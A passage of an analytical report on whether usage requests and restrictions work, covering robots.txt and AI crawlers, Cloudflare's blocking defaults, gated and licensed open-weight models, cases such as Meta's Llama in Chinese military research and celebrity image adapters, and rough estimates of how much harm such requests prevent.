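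A site owner who builds a technical barrier has a stronger claim under the same Act. In 2026 another federal judge considered SearchGuard, which Google uses to keep automated programs out of its search results, partly with CAPTCHAs (puzzles that tell people from machines). Reddit accused the scraping company SerpApi of getting past SearchGuard by imitating human visitors, and Perplexity of using SerpApi's tool to collect Reddit posts. The defendants argued that SearchGuard couldn't be controlling access to pages that any person could read. The judge compared it to a door that uses facial recognition to open for residents but not for other visitors, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), and let most of Reddit's claims under the Act proceed, though Reddit still has to prove them. If other courts agree, a technical barrier will give site owners legal backing that a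 request alone doesn't.

The European Union gives requests more legal force. Its 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, but owners can opt out by expressly reserving their rights. For online material, they should do so in a machine-readable form. Robots.txt is an obvious way to do this, although banning crawlers from a page isn't quite the same as reserving rights over its text.

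The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 explains what that involves, and developers who sign its copyright chapter commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models, including with fines.

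No one seems to have measured yet how crawlers have responded to either legal development. Six days before the first Ziff Davis ruling, OpenAI stopped promising that ChatGPT-User would obey robots.txt, so the ruling can't have prompted that change. TollBit's latest European figures cover the first half of 2026, before the Commission could impose fines. Comparing European and American sites later would help only if companies run their crawlers differently in the two places, and they might find it simpler to follow the European rules everywhere.

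### Blocking crawlers instead of asking

A website can also refuse to send a page to a crawler. Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites as an ordinary browser, then again under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. Of these sites, 1,433 (14%) sent the page to the browser but not to the crawlers. The true share is probably higher, because another 1,487 sites blocked the researchers' software whatever name it used, and some sites may block by internet address instead of by name.

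Only 35 of the 1,433 sites also named the two crawlers in robots.txt, so counts of robots.txt rules miss many owners who object to AI crawlers.

Many sites leave the blocking to Cloudflare, whose network sits between visitors and more than 20% of web domains. In 2024 Cloudflare offered a "Block AI Bots" button, which Liu and colleagues tested by sending requests to their own site under hundreds of crawler names. The button stopped 17 AI crawlers and fetchers, including ChatGPT-User, but let through Apple's crawler and OpenAI's search crawler. Cloudflare didn't publish a list of the bots it blocked, so site owners couldn't easily tell which ones the button stopped. Of 1,875 popular Cloudflare sites, only 107 (5.7%) had the feature on in October 2024.

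The test shows which names Cloudflare refused, but the researchers didn't test how well it recognises programs that hide their names, like the one that loaded pages for Grok. A block probably adds most against a program that identifies itself but ignores robots.txt, as Bytespider did. It adds little against crawlers that would have obeyed robots.txt anyway.

Blocking also can't replace every request. A site that blocks Google's crawler may disappear from Google's search results, so an owner who wants to stay in the results but out of the training data can only ban "Google-Extended" in robots.txt and trust Google to comply.

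### Cloudflare's new defaults

Cloudflare has since made blocking more automatic. PPC Land reports that for websites joining Cloudflare's network from 15 September 2026, the company blocks training crawlers and user-triggered fetchers by default on pages with adverts, but still allows search crawlers. A crawler that combines search and training, as Google's does, now has to satisfy the rules for both, so Cloudflare will block it for customers who have chosen to block training, unless they opt out. This gives Google a reason to use separate crawlers for search and training, which a line in robots.txt never did.

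Blocking AI crawlers by default could matter more than any improvement in the blocking itself. Most artists Liu and colleagues surveyed wanted to keep AI crawlers out, but few of the Squarespace sites in their separate sample of artists' websites used the button that asks crawlers to stay away. A default also protects site owners who have never heard of crawlers, but it blocks AI assistants for owners who might have welcomed them.

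Cloudflare will also remove "Verified" status from crawlers that abuse site owners' stated preferences, and it blocks crawlers without that status by default. It calls the loss of trusted status across its network "a deterrent with teeth". Cloudflare's *New Robots.txt tab for tracking crawler compliance* describes a tool that makes breaches more likely to be noticed by showing customers which crawlers requested forbidden pages, who operates them and how often they did it.

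Both measures depend on the crawler identifying itself. A company that gives its crawler's real name can lose its status, while one that disguises its crawler as a browser only has to avoid detection. Tougher penalties could lead some operators to obey and others to disguise their crawlers. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it benefits if site owners think requests alone are useless. No independent study seems to have measured how crawlers have behaved since the new defaults began.

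### Gates on model downloads

Someone who releases a model can add a gate, a step that users must complete before they can download the files. On Hugging Face, a developer can require people to log in, share their username and email address, and accept the model's terms. The developer can also ask additional questions, and can either approve all requests automatically or review each one.

Unlike an anonymous download, even an automatic gate has users read the terms and promise to follow them, and it gives the developer an address for sending reminders. But anyone can invent a name or open a new email account, and the gate doesn't show what people do with the files afterwards.

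A gate also stops controlling access once a single user shares the files. In February 2023, Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA language models to applicants it approved, for non-commercial research only. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights without applying to Meta or agreeing to its terms.

Even if almost everyone complies, a leak becomes likely when enough people have the weights. Suppose a developer approves *n* people and each has a probability *p* of leaking the weights, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1,000 people have access and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. Careful vetting reduces *p*, but a developer who wants a model to be widely used also wants *n* to be large.

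Hosting sites can block access altogether. In 2022 the machine learning researcher Yannic Kilcher trained GPT-4chan on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan board known for hate speech, and put the model on Hugging Face. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how the company's chief executive first said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and made it harder for non-experts to use. Staff then decided to block it completely, although the site had no content policy covering such a case. The block stopped new downloads from Hugging Face but couldn't remove the copies people already had.

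### Clearer signals

Several groups are trying to write better requests. Robots.txt gives site owners no standard way to specify what a crawler may do with the pages it reads, so in 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardised robots.txt, set up a working group on AI preferences to agree on a vocabulary for this. The same year, Creative Commons, known for its copyright licences, proposed "CC signals", which would let people who share data ask AI developers for something in return, such as credit or a contribution.

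Site owners can add Cloudflare's Content-Signal line to robots.txt to state separately whether they agree to search, AI training and the use of their pages in AI answers. A newer field covers what a program may keep: nothing, an excerpt with a link, or the full text.

Few sites have adopted such signals so far. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues checked 569 start-up websites in October 2026 and found a Content-Signal line on 26 (4.6%). Start-ups generally want to be found, so publishers may well use it more. In 2024, Liu and colleagues found an older signal, a "noai" tag in the page itself, on only 17 of the 10,000 most popular websites.

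A clearer signal could still help companies that want to comply, because they would no longer have to guess whether a ban on crawling also covers AI answers. It could also help a court or regulator tell more easily when someone had ignored an owner's wishes. But clear wording doesn't give an unwilling company a reason to comply. The W3C group also wrote detailed rules for complying with Do Not Track, *Tracking Compliance and Scope*, but abandoned them because too few companies adopted them.

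## How have usage conditions on open model weights fared so far?

Users have openly broken the usage conditions on open model weights, and developers have rarely done more than object. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) found that no AI developer had yet gone to court to enforce such terms. Some companies seem to follow the conditions, but compliance usually leaves no public record, so nobody knows how common it is.

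### How a RAIL licence passes its restrictions on

A Responsible AI License, or RAIL, lets people use a model but forbids certain uses. The open versions also let anyone alter and share the model. BigScience (2022), a collaboration of more than 1,000 volunteer researchers, wrote an open RAIL for general use by adapting the terms it had drafted for its own language model, BLOOM. The licence forbids 13 kinds of use, including harassing people, impersonating them without consent, giving medical advice and predicting who will commit a crime.

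Suppose a university releases a model under this licence, and a company fine-tunes it and sells access to the result. The company must write the same restrictions into its own terms as "an enforceable provision", give a copy of the licence to everyone who receives the model, and require its users to comply. It can also add terms of its own. Anyone who passes on the company's version has the same duties. The restrictions also apply to a new model trained on the first model's output.

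The licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but this right is of little use once the weights are on a computer the developer can't reach.

It is less clear who can act against a breach. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Mitchell, a lawyer, imagines someone using a company's improved version of a BigScience model to harass him online. He can't tell from the licence whether he, the company or BigScience could sue, or whether the company would have to. The licence requires the company to make the restrictions enforceable but doesn't clearly require it to enforce them.

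### Do the restrictions bind anyone?

An open licence normally gets its force from copyright. Copying a protected work without permission is illegal, and the licence grants permission on certain conditions. Someone who breaks the conditions loses the permission, and the owner can sue them even if the two have never dealt with each other. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, people need no permission to copy them, so the developer can't enforce the conditions by withdrawing permission.

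Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect model weights in the United States. The US Copyright Office requires a human to have exercised creative control over a work. The developers of a model choose its training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers. Copyright also doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, and the weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

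Developers can reasonably reply that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, even though people can't read it and it exists only to make a machine do something. They can also argue that someone who downloads a model copies the whole file exactly, as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. I find that distinction persuasive, but no court seems to have ruled on it.

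Copyright may protect other parts of a release, most likely the software that runs the model, but a user can usually replace that software with newly written code. A developer could also claim that the weights are a compilation of the training data. However, most developers don't own that data, and many are defending themselves against copyright owners who say that models contain their works. Claiming that the weights are a compilation would support those owners' argument.

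A contract doesn't depend on copyright, but it binds only the people who agreed to it. If one person accepts a developer's terms and posts the weights elsewhere, a stranger who downloads that copy hasn't agreed to those terms. The first person may not have done anything wrong either, since open-weight licences allow sharing. Some users never see any terms. For example, Henderson and Lemley reproduce a Hugging Face page where Stability AI let people use its image model without linking to any terms.

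Even a clear agreement might fail in some American courts. Federal copyright law can override a contract that restricts copying something copyright doesn't protect, though courts disagree about when it does. Clauses against building a competing model are the most vulnerable. A ban on impersonating real people is more likely to survive, because it protects privacy rather than control over copying. The developer would still have to prove its losses from the breach.

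A developer would therefore have the best chance of enforcing its terms against a known user who clicked to accept them and then broke a narrow ban on a harmful use. Gating downloads makes such a case more likely.

Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to forbid harmful uses directly, and some legal action so far has worked that way. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make intimate images of people without their consent. The case rested on California's law against unlawful business practices, so it didn't depend on whether the models' licences were valid. None of the models' developers had brought a similar case.

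### Can a licence work without lawsuits?

Supporters of RAIL licences think the licences can influence people even without the courts. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) leaves enforcement aside and describes licences as a way to spread norms. A programmer who chooses the GPL tells other programmers to share their improvements, and most companies understand and respect that message whatever the exact legal terms. Pistilli and colleagues, all from Hugging Face, hope that each user will pass restrictions on AI models on to the next, until the restrictions become just as familiar.

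The GPL's norms developed with the backing of successful lawsuits, so the comparison with it is less helpful than it looks. Pistilli and colleagues also don't report how often people follow either kind of licence. A norm has to reach people to influence them, and programmers almost never keep behavioural-use licences when they build a model into an application.

A doubtful legal threat can still deter people, however. Mitchell expects it to work on those who read the terms and know they could be found and held to account. Henderson and Lemley say that companies may obey weak terms to avoid a long lawsuit, even one they would probably win. Henderson and Lemley also say they have personally seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. Machine learning researchers tend to take such terms seriously too. According to one news report, a prominent researcher left Google because it had trained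 a model on the output of OpenAI's GPT-4. Google denied using ChatGPT data, and the researcher soon returned.

The people who follow usage terms may not be the ones a developer worries about. Meta's use policy for its open-weight model Llama 3.2 forbids users to circumvent safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research. A university team might cancel a useful safety test because of that clause, while someone planning a fraud would ignore it.

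### More restricted models, but a smaller share

The number of models with behavioural-use clauses has kept growing, but the number with other licences has grown faster. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues counted licences with such clauses on Hugging Face up to January 2024 in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024). Several of the same researchers, including McDuff and Korjakow, repeated the count in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025), which examined 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a licence.

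| Date | Models under RAIL licences | Share of licensed models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |
| 2025 | About 79,000 | 12.1% |

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which restrict use, fell from 24% of licensed models in January 2024 to 12.1% in 2025. The real fall was probably slightly larger, because the 2025 count used a broader definition of RAIL. The 2024 figure also leaves out 3,566 models under the Llama 2 licence, which restricts use too. Open source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 covered 61.5% of licensed models in 2025. McDuff and colleagues describe RAIL adoption as growing, which is true of the number of models but not of their share.

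Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator released under a RAIL licence in 2022, probably explains much of the early surge. By January 2024, text-to-image models were the type most often under a behavioural-use licence. Anyone who publishes an altered version of a RAIL model has to keep the restrictions, so many developers of these models may have inherited their licence rather than chosen it.

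McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had chosen to release well-known projects under licences with usage conditions. The developers wanted to share their work but worried about how people would use it. One had found that writing a suitable licence took expertise and resources that the project didn't have. The researchers built a website that produces a custom licence from a list of clauses, and people used it to make 308 licences in 14 months. The most popular type allowed only research.

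Several leading developers have moved towards fewer restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but released its R1 model under the MIT licence, and Google made a similar change with Gemma 4. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K2.5 in 2026 under the MIT licence with one added condition about giving credit. But about a fifth of the popular models that Chae and colleagues examined still had a use policy, usually built into a custom licence.

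None of these counts measures whether anyone obeys the restrictions. McDuff and colleagues write that tools for tracking adherence are "severely lacking". A code scanner can detect that an application loads a certain model, but it may not detect what the application does with it. A hidden fingerprint in the weights or a watermark in the output might one day link a harmful image to the model that made it, though somebody would still have to find the image and report it.

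McDuff and colleagues conclude that developers urgently need better tools, because cynicism about the licences might otherwise grow. Two of them helped to propose behavioural-use licences, so they have a stake in the idea. But their complaint about missing evidence is as useful to critics of the licences as to supporters.

### Which restrictions cost a model its EU exemption?

The EU's AI Act gives developers a reason to drop some conditions, because it exempts open source general-purpose models from certain duties to document the model and inform the companies that build on it. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, notes that developers of these models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

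According to guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model with published weights still loses the exemption if its licence allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires separate permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence appears to fail, because it requires services with more than 700 million users to ask Meta for a licence.

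The guidelines allow some proportionate safety terms, such as a ban on uses that would seriously endanger the public, so a short list of dangerous uses might be acceptable. It is less clear whether the Commission would accept BigScience's longer list, which bans medical advice completely. The Act's exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, so loosening a licence wouldn't qualify their developers for it.

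### CLIP and Whisper: advice without a duty

The clearest tests of a usage request are models whose licence allows every use but whose model card advises against some. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021 under the MIT licence, judges how well text matches an image. In the model card, OpenAI calls any deployed use, commercial or not, "currently out of scope", because CLIP's performance varies with the categories it has to choose between and each use therefore needs its own testing. OpenAI also rules out surveillance and facial recognition, however well the model performs.

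Developers deployed CLIP anyway. The first versions of Stable Diffusion used the part of CLIP that processes text to interpret users' prompts, and companies sold image generation services built on them. This was a deployed use, though it may not have been the kind OpenAI was worried about, since Stable Diffusion didn't use CLIP to sort pictures into categories. The MIT licence gave OpenAI no grounds to stop this, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have tried.

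Because the card says "currently", a developer who reads it years later also can't tell whether OpenAI still objects to every deployed use or just never updated the page.

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text model, in 2022. Its licence is also permissive, and its model card recommends against using it in "high-risk domains" such as decision-making, where mistakes could have serious results. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a tool based on Whisper to transcribe and summarise conversations with patients. Researchers had found that Whisper sometimes transcribes sentences that nobody said.

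The tool's maker, Nabla, had adapted Whisper to medical language, and said it knew about the invented text and was working on the problem. Medical transcription looks very close to what the card advised against, because doctors rely on notes when they decide on treatment. Nabla could argue that a doctor makes the decisions and can correct the notes, but a busy doctor may not notice a plausible invention. OpenAI said it was working to make such errors rarer. It didn't withdraw anyone's permission to use the model, and couldn't have done so under this licence.

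The CLIP and Whisper model cards didn't stop companies that wanted to build a product, but they may still have had some effect. Another hospital supplier may have read the Whisper card and bought a different system, or tested Whisper more carefully before using it. Complying fully was also difficult, because a company would have had to give up its product or find another model.

Microsoft has asked less of people who use its Phi models. According to McDuff and colleagues, it releases them under open source licences and advises users to obey the law and consider high-risk uses carefully. A company can follow this advice and still launch its product, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company had followed it.

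### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta's terms for Llama prohibit military use. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that six researchers in China had nonetheless adapted a Llama model into a military tool called ChatBIT. Two of the six were from institutes under the Chinese army's main research academy. The team had trained the model on 100,000 military dialogue records to help gather intelligence and make operational decisions.

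The breach became known because the researchers had described it in an academic paper that June. In another paper, two researchers at a Chinese aviation company with ties to the military wrote about using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from aircraft. A third paper described using Llama for police intelligence.

Reuters reported that ChatBIT was built on Llama 2 but gave that model's release date as February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama models, so it is unclear which version the team used and which terms applied. Reuters also couldn't confirm what ChatBIT could do or whether the army had ever used it. A Meta vice president called the amount of data used to train ChatBIT "a drop in the ocean".

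Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". It had few other options, because it couldn't delete the researchers' copies, and a lawsuit against Chinese military institutes would probably have achieved little even with a watertight licence.

Within days, Meta announced that it had loosened its policy to let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta’s AI Technology for Military Purposes* presents the change as a response to the Chinese research. The timing fits, but an arrangement with government agencies and large contractors probably took longer than a few days to prepare.

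Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite the case in *Beyond the Binary* to show that licence terms for open weights are often hard to enforce. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, makes the same point. They are right about enforcement, but a few papers by researchers with military links are almost no evidence of whether other Llama users comply, because a foreign army is about the least likely user to obey an American company's terms.

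### Image adapters that depict real people

The largest count of likely breaches comes from image generators. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched the model-sharing site Civitai for image models tagged as depicting a celebrity and found 34,439, most of them adapters. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. Some depicted people who were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

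The researchers then looked more closely at versions of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They identified 2,083 versions meant to depict real people, and 96% of those depicted women. They found no sign that any of the women had agreed to this.

These numbers are not a direct count of licence breaches. BigScience's terms forbid impersonating people without their consent, and Henderson and Lemley report that almost all licences on open image models contain terms that would rule out intimate images made without consent. But an adapter can also produce an ordinary portrait, and nobody knows what people made with the adapters they downloaded. The figures also leave out anything people shared privately.

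Still, many uploaders made their intentions fairly clear. About 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", and some descriptions mentioned that the model had been trained on sexual images. A small group of uploaders posted many of the models. Of the 2,804 uploaders, one had posted 975 models, while about half had posted only one.

Henderson and Lemley know of no case in which a developer sued anyone who used its image model this way. The sites that hosted the adapters had much more control. Models of real people made up about 18% of the versions that Hawkins and colleagues examined on Civitai but about 4% of those on Hugging Face. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people in it. Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its pages but didn't clearly prohibit models that could make them.

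The stricter rule may explain some of that gap, but the two sites also attract different users, and the researchers selected models from them in different ways. Hugging Face still hosted almost 200 such models, apparently because it relied on people to report them.

Civitai did better with a rule it actively enforced. It banned realistic depictions of children, and the researchers found no models designed to produce them. It had also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child abuse images. Those images are illegal, so the threat of prosecution must have helped, but the site could also reject a model before anyone could download it.

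### Kimi inside Cursor

The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model was about credit rather than harmful use. The licence requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or earning more than $20 million a month, to display the model's name prominently. In March 2026 Cursor, the American maker of an AI code editor, announced a model called Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi. A user soon noticed a reference to Kimi in the underlying model's name. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's weights and trained them much further.

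Cursor's revenue was far above the threshold, so critics accused it of breaking the licence. Moonshot employees seemed to complain at first, but the company later congratulated Cursor. It said the use was authorised through a commercial arrangement with Fireworks AI, which hosts models. That arrangement may have replaced the public licence, so Cursor may not have broken any terms. One of Cursor's founders admitted that leaving Kimi out of the announcement had been a mistake and promised to name the base model next time.

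This is the only one of these cases in which the user eventually gave the developer what it wanted. Cursor had little to lose by naming Kimi, and it had a reputation among programmers to protect. The omission was also easy to prove once someone saw the model's name.

### Where compliance would show

Evidence of compliance is scarce partly because compliance is harder to see than violation. The ChatBIT team named Llama in a paper, and the adapters were on public web pages. But a laboratory that rejected Llama because of its military ban would name another model in its paper and have no reason to explain the choice. Journalists are also more likely to report that an army broke an American company's terms than that a bank's lawyers read a licence and chose another model.

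The law firm Cooley tells businesses that the licence is often the first legal question to settle about an open-weight model. Its guide recommends checking for forbidden purposes and for limits on commercial use and number of users, and tracing where an altered model came from. If a company rejected a model after following this advice, the only record might be an internal email. The guide doesn't show how many companies do this, and Cooley has an interest in persuading businesses that they need a lawyer.

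A few developers have publicly complied. DeepSeek used other companies' models as the base for smaller versions of R1. Chae and colleagues note that these versions are subject to the original models' licences as well as DeepSeek's own MIT licence. DeepSeek could have ignored the older terms, as many people who publish altered models do. But it gave up very little by keeping them, and its compliance doesn't show that users of the smaller models obey the restrictions.

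Ai2 seems to have taken its own restrictions seriously too. It first released Dolma, the dataset behind its OLMo models, under a licence that restricted use. McDuff and colleagues report that Ai2 then switched the dataset to a more permissive licence, which allowed it to release the models under Apache 2.0. Ai2 would have had less reason to change the terms if it thought nobody followed them.

Meta's exception for the American military suggests something similar. Contractors willing to ignore the ban wouldn't have needed permission, so at least some of them had probably avoided Llama or limited what they did with it. Chinese military researchers ignored the ban, but it may have restrained American companies, which employ lawyers and have government contracts to protect.

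Requests for exceptions may be the best source of further evidence of this kind. People who intend to ignore a term don't usually ask to be excused from it, so IBM's yearly letters to Douglas Crockford about his "Good, not Evil" clause are informative. Model developers presumably receive such letters too. If they published how many they get and what the writers want to do, outsiders could at least see which conditions lead people to ask for permission.

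## What effect should one expect from a request attached to new model weights?

A request attached to new model weights will probably change how some companies use the model but prevent very little serious harm. Nobody has measured either effect, so any figure is a rough estimate based on evidence about crawlers, contracts, datasets and licences.

### A simple estimate

One can estimate the share of unwanted use that a request prevents by dividing the unwanted use that would happen without the request among groups of users. For each group, *s* is its share of that use, *a* is the chance that the request reaches someone in the group, and *c* is the chance that someone it reaches gives up the use because of it. The share prevented is the sum of *s × a × c* over all the groups.

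The numbers below are illustrative guesses, and nobody has measured them for any model.

| Group | *s* | *a* | *c* | Unwanted use prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 10.8% |
| Small developers using repackaged copies | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0% |
| Determined misusers | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| Total | 1.0 | | | About 13% |

Large firms have lawyers who read licences, which justifies a high *a*. Their *c* of 0.6 may be too high, since fewer than half of the websites that researchers could test responded to Global Privacy Control, even though a law backed it. If their *c* is only 0.3, the total falls to about 8%. Small developers have a low *a* because repackaged copies rarely include the terms. Determined misusers may well have read the terms on the original page, but that makes almost no difference to what they do.

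Some uses do far more damage than others, so a developer may care more about the share of harm prevented. Suppose large firms would cause 2% of the harm, small developers 8% and determined misusers 90%. With the same *a* and *c*, the request prevents only about 2% of the harm.

The request reduces harm much less than it reduces use because large firms account for more than four-fifths of the use it prevents. These firms have customers and reputations to protect, so they are likely to comply but also unlikely to cause serious harm with the model. People planning serious harm are already willing to break the criminal law, so a sentence on a model card won't stop many of them. Publicising the request wouldn't help much either, because it would prevent just under 11% of the harm even if every large firm and small developer saw it and obeyed.

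The formula ignores people who give up this model but do the same thing with another. The groups also aren't independent. A skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. One team that ignores a request can therefore supply a dangerous version to thousands of people who never see the request.

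### How far the comparison with crawlers goes

The best measurements of a request's effect come from robots.txt. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) helps to separate *a* from *c*. The researchers put a series of robots.txt files on one busy website, each for two weeks, and compared how bots behaved under the stricter files and the site's usual one. When the file banned most bots from every page, 15 of 47 bots never fetched it, so they probably didn't know about the ban.

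During the ban, 77% of the requests from AI data scrapers were for robots.txt, the only file they were still allowed to load. The figure was 35% for AI search crawlers and 1% for headless browsers, which run without a visible window and are often used for scraping. These percentages are rough, because a bot that checks robots.txt repeatedly will have a high percentage even if it also loads some banned pages. But GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Amazonbot made notable efforts to comply, which fits the assumption that large, identifiable companies respond most.

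Usage requests are harder to make effective for model weights than for websites. Someone who downloads a model may read its card once or not at all, whereas a well-behaved crawler keeps checking robots.txt. Private use of a model also leaves no record like a website's log, so the user has no reputational reason to comply.

Cloud hosts could enforce some requests that model developers cannot. The largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run, so many people will use them through a company that runs them on its own servers. That company can adopt the developer's request as its own rule and check whether customers follow it. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), for example, OpenAI monitors its services and can cut off people who break its rules.

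Suppose half of the small developers' unwanted use in the example went through hosts that made the request a rule and stopped half of that use. The total prevented would rise from 13% to about 25%. Most of that gain would come from enforcement, but the hosts might not have made the rule if the model's developer hadn't asked.

Model hubs can also turn a developer's wish into a rule. Hugging Face's content policy restricts anything that violates an applicable licence. Gorwa and Veale describe how, in 2023, the site removed a model that apparently let users make China's leader, Xi Jinping, appear to sing whatever they liked. Staff cited the underlying software's licence, which prohibited political activities. Hugging Face later said that the rights holder had requested the removal. The software's author could hardly have stopped the model alone, but the hub's rule may have suppressed legitimate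 satire. The rule worked only because the model was on a public page under a revealing name.

Intermediaries can spread requests as well as enforce them. Mehri and colleagues report that Cloudflare announced it would add a line about search and AI use to the robots.txt files it manages for customers. A model hub could similarly copy a developer's request onto the page of every fine-tuned version. Jewitt and colleagues recommend that Hugging Face and GitHub do something similar for licences, by automatically showing the terms of the original work and warning about conflicts.

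### Credit the model

A request for credit should have the largest effect of the four considered here, because giving credit takes little effort and others can often check whether it was given. The main obstacle is that users don't know about the request or don't remember it. *Attribution Required* (2017) surveyed programmers who had copied code from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site whose licence requires credit. Of these, 49% said they hadn't given credit the last time they did so. In a second survey, only 32% knew that credit was required.

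Credit is more common when software adds it automatically. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined about 14,000 code changes, nearly all of which mentioned an AI tool. Programmers explicitly credited the tool in 80.5% of the changes involving Anthropic's Claude, but in 9.0% of those involving GitHub Copilot. Anthropic's coding tool adds a credit line by default, which probably explains much of the gap.

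A clear request with a line ready to copy will probably raise the share of public products that name the model by 10 to 20 percentage points. Most of the increase will come from companies that, like Cursor, care what programmers think of them. A randomised test would show this forecast to be too optimistic if it found an increase below five points, and too cautious if it found one above 30.

### Report safety problems

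Reporting a problem takes time and may embarrass a company whose product has it, and nobody can tell who didn't report one. Perhaps one in 200 users who encounter a problem will report it because of the request.

A low reporting rate may be enough for common problems. If 1,000 people encounter the same flaw and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. If only 20 people encounter it, the chance is under 10%. The request should therefore produce reports of common faults but miss most of the rare ones, which may be the most dangerous.

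A developer with many models could test this forecast by adding the request to a random half of the model pages and counting the distinct problems that users report. The forecast is wrong if the request reveals no additional common faults, or if it reveals rare faults about as reliably as common ones.

Even a good report is less useful for open weights than for a hosted model. Tse and colleagues note that a host can fix its model for everyone at once, while people with their own copies have to choose to install an update.

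### Keep it out of medical decisions

Whisper's model card contained a similar request, but a company still built a medical transcription tool on the model. This request will probably stop only 5% to 15% of the medical products that companies would otherwise have built on the new model, mostly because a supplier's lawyers or a hospital's buyers prefer a model without such a warning. Other companies will keep the model and add a disclaimer or require a doctor's approval, which may improve safety or just be a formality. People who ask a model on their own laptop about their symptoms will carry on almost exactly as before.

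The forecast would be too high if similar models with and without the request ended up in equal numbers of medical products, and too low if the request removed more than a quarter of the products. Researchers shouldn't credit the request with caution that medical regulators would have required anyway. They should also check what the companies used instead, because patients would be worse off if a supplier switched to a less accurate model whose card had no warning.

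### Do not use it for weapons

Nearly everyone will comply with a request not to use a model for weapons, but the request will have almost no effect. Hardly anyone who downloads a model wants to build a weapon, and those who do won't be deterred by it. The request will probably prevent less than 1% of the harm from terrorists and hostile armies. Chinese military researchers, for example, used Llama although Meta's terms prohibited military use.

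The request could have a larger effect on lawful defence work. Meta's exception for American agencies and contractors suggests that some of them had avoided Llama because of its terms. If defence companies used a model with this request as often as a similar model without it, this part of the forecast would be wrong.

The forecast about attackers is much harder to test, because attacks are rare and planned in secret. Court records or seized computers would provide strong evidence against the forecast if they showed that would-be attackers had repeatedly rejected a model because of its terms.

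Developers can do more about weapons before release. Tse and colleagues describe filtering dangerous material out of the training data as one of the most durable defences. A user can still give the model the missing information, but filtering, unlike a request, doesn't depend on the user's goodwill.

### Wording, pledges and text that travels

A few specific requests should work better than a long policy. Chae and colleagues want model cards to contain more safety information, but they acknowledge that mandatory disclosures in other fields often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. "Don't let the model choose a treatment without a doctor's approval" is easier to follow than a warning about "high-risk domains". The developer can give a reason for the request and put both beside the sample code, where users are more likely to see them.

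People respond strongly to a timely reminder when they lose nothing by complying. In *Copyright-Bench* (2026), Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt had 176 people choose pictures for web pages, merchandise and slide decks. Half the pictures were free to use and half were under copyright, but they looked alike. People chose a copyrighted picture about 36% of the time when the instructions didn't mention copyright, and about 2% of the time when they were told to respect it. This corresponds to a *c* of about 0.9, though the groups were small.

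A model's developer can't expect anything like that effect, because the reminder in the experiment came from whoever set the task, not from the pictures' owners, and an equally good free picture was always available. But the developer could make compliance easier by naming an alternative. For example, a request to avoid medical use could point to a model tested for that purpose.

AI agents may increasingly choose models on people's behalf, and the AI models tested responded less to the reminder than people did. When Hui and colleagues gave the same tasks to 11 AI models from 2024 and 2025, the models chose copyrighted pictures 38% to 50% of the time without a reminder and 10% to 25% with one.

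A pledge at download would commit users to following the request. Chae and colleagues propose requiring people to acknowledge safety information before downloading a model. The developer should also collect email addresses and send reminders, since the recruiters' non-compete clause had no detectable effect until they received a reminder. But a pledge doesn't cover people who get a copy elsewhere.

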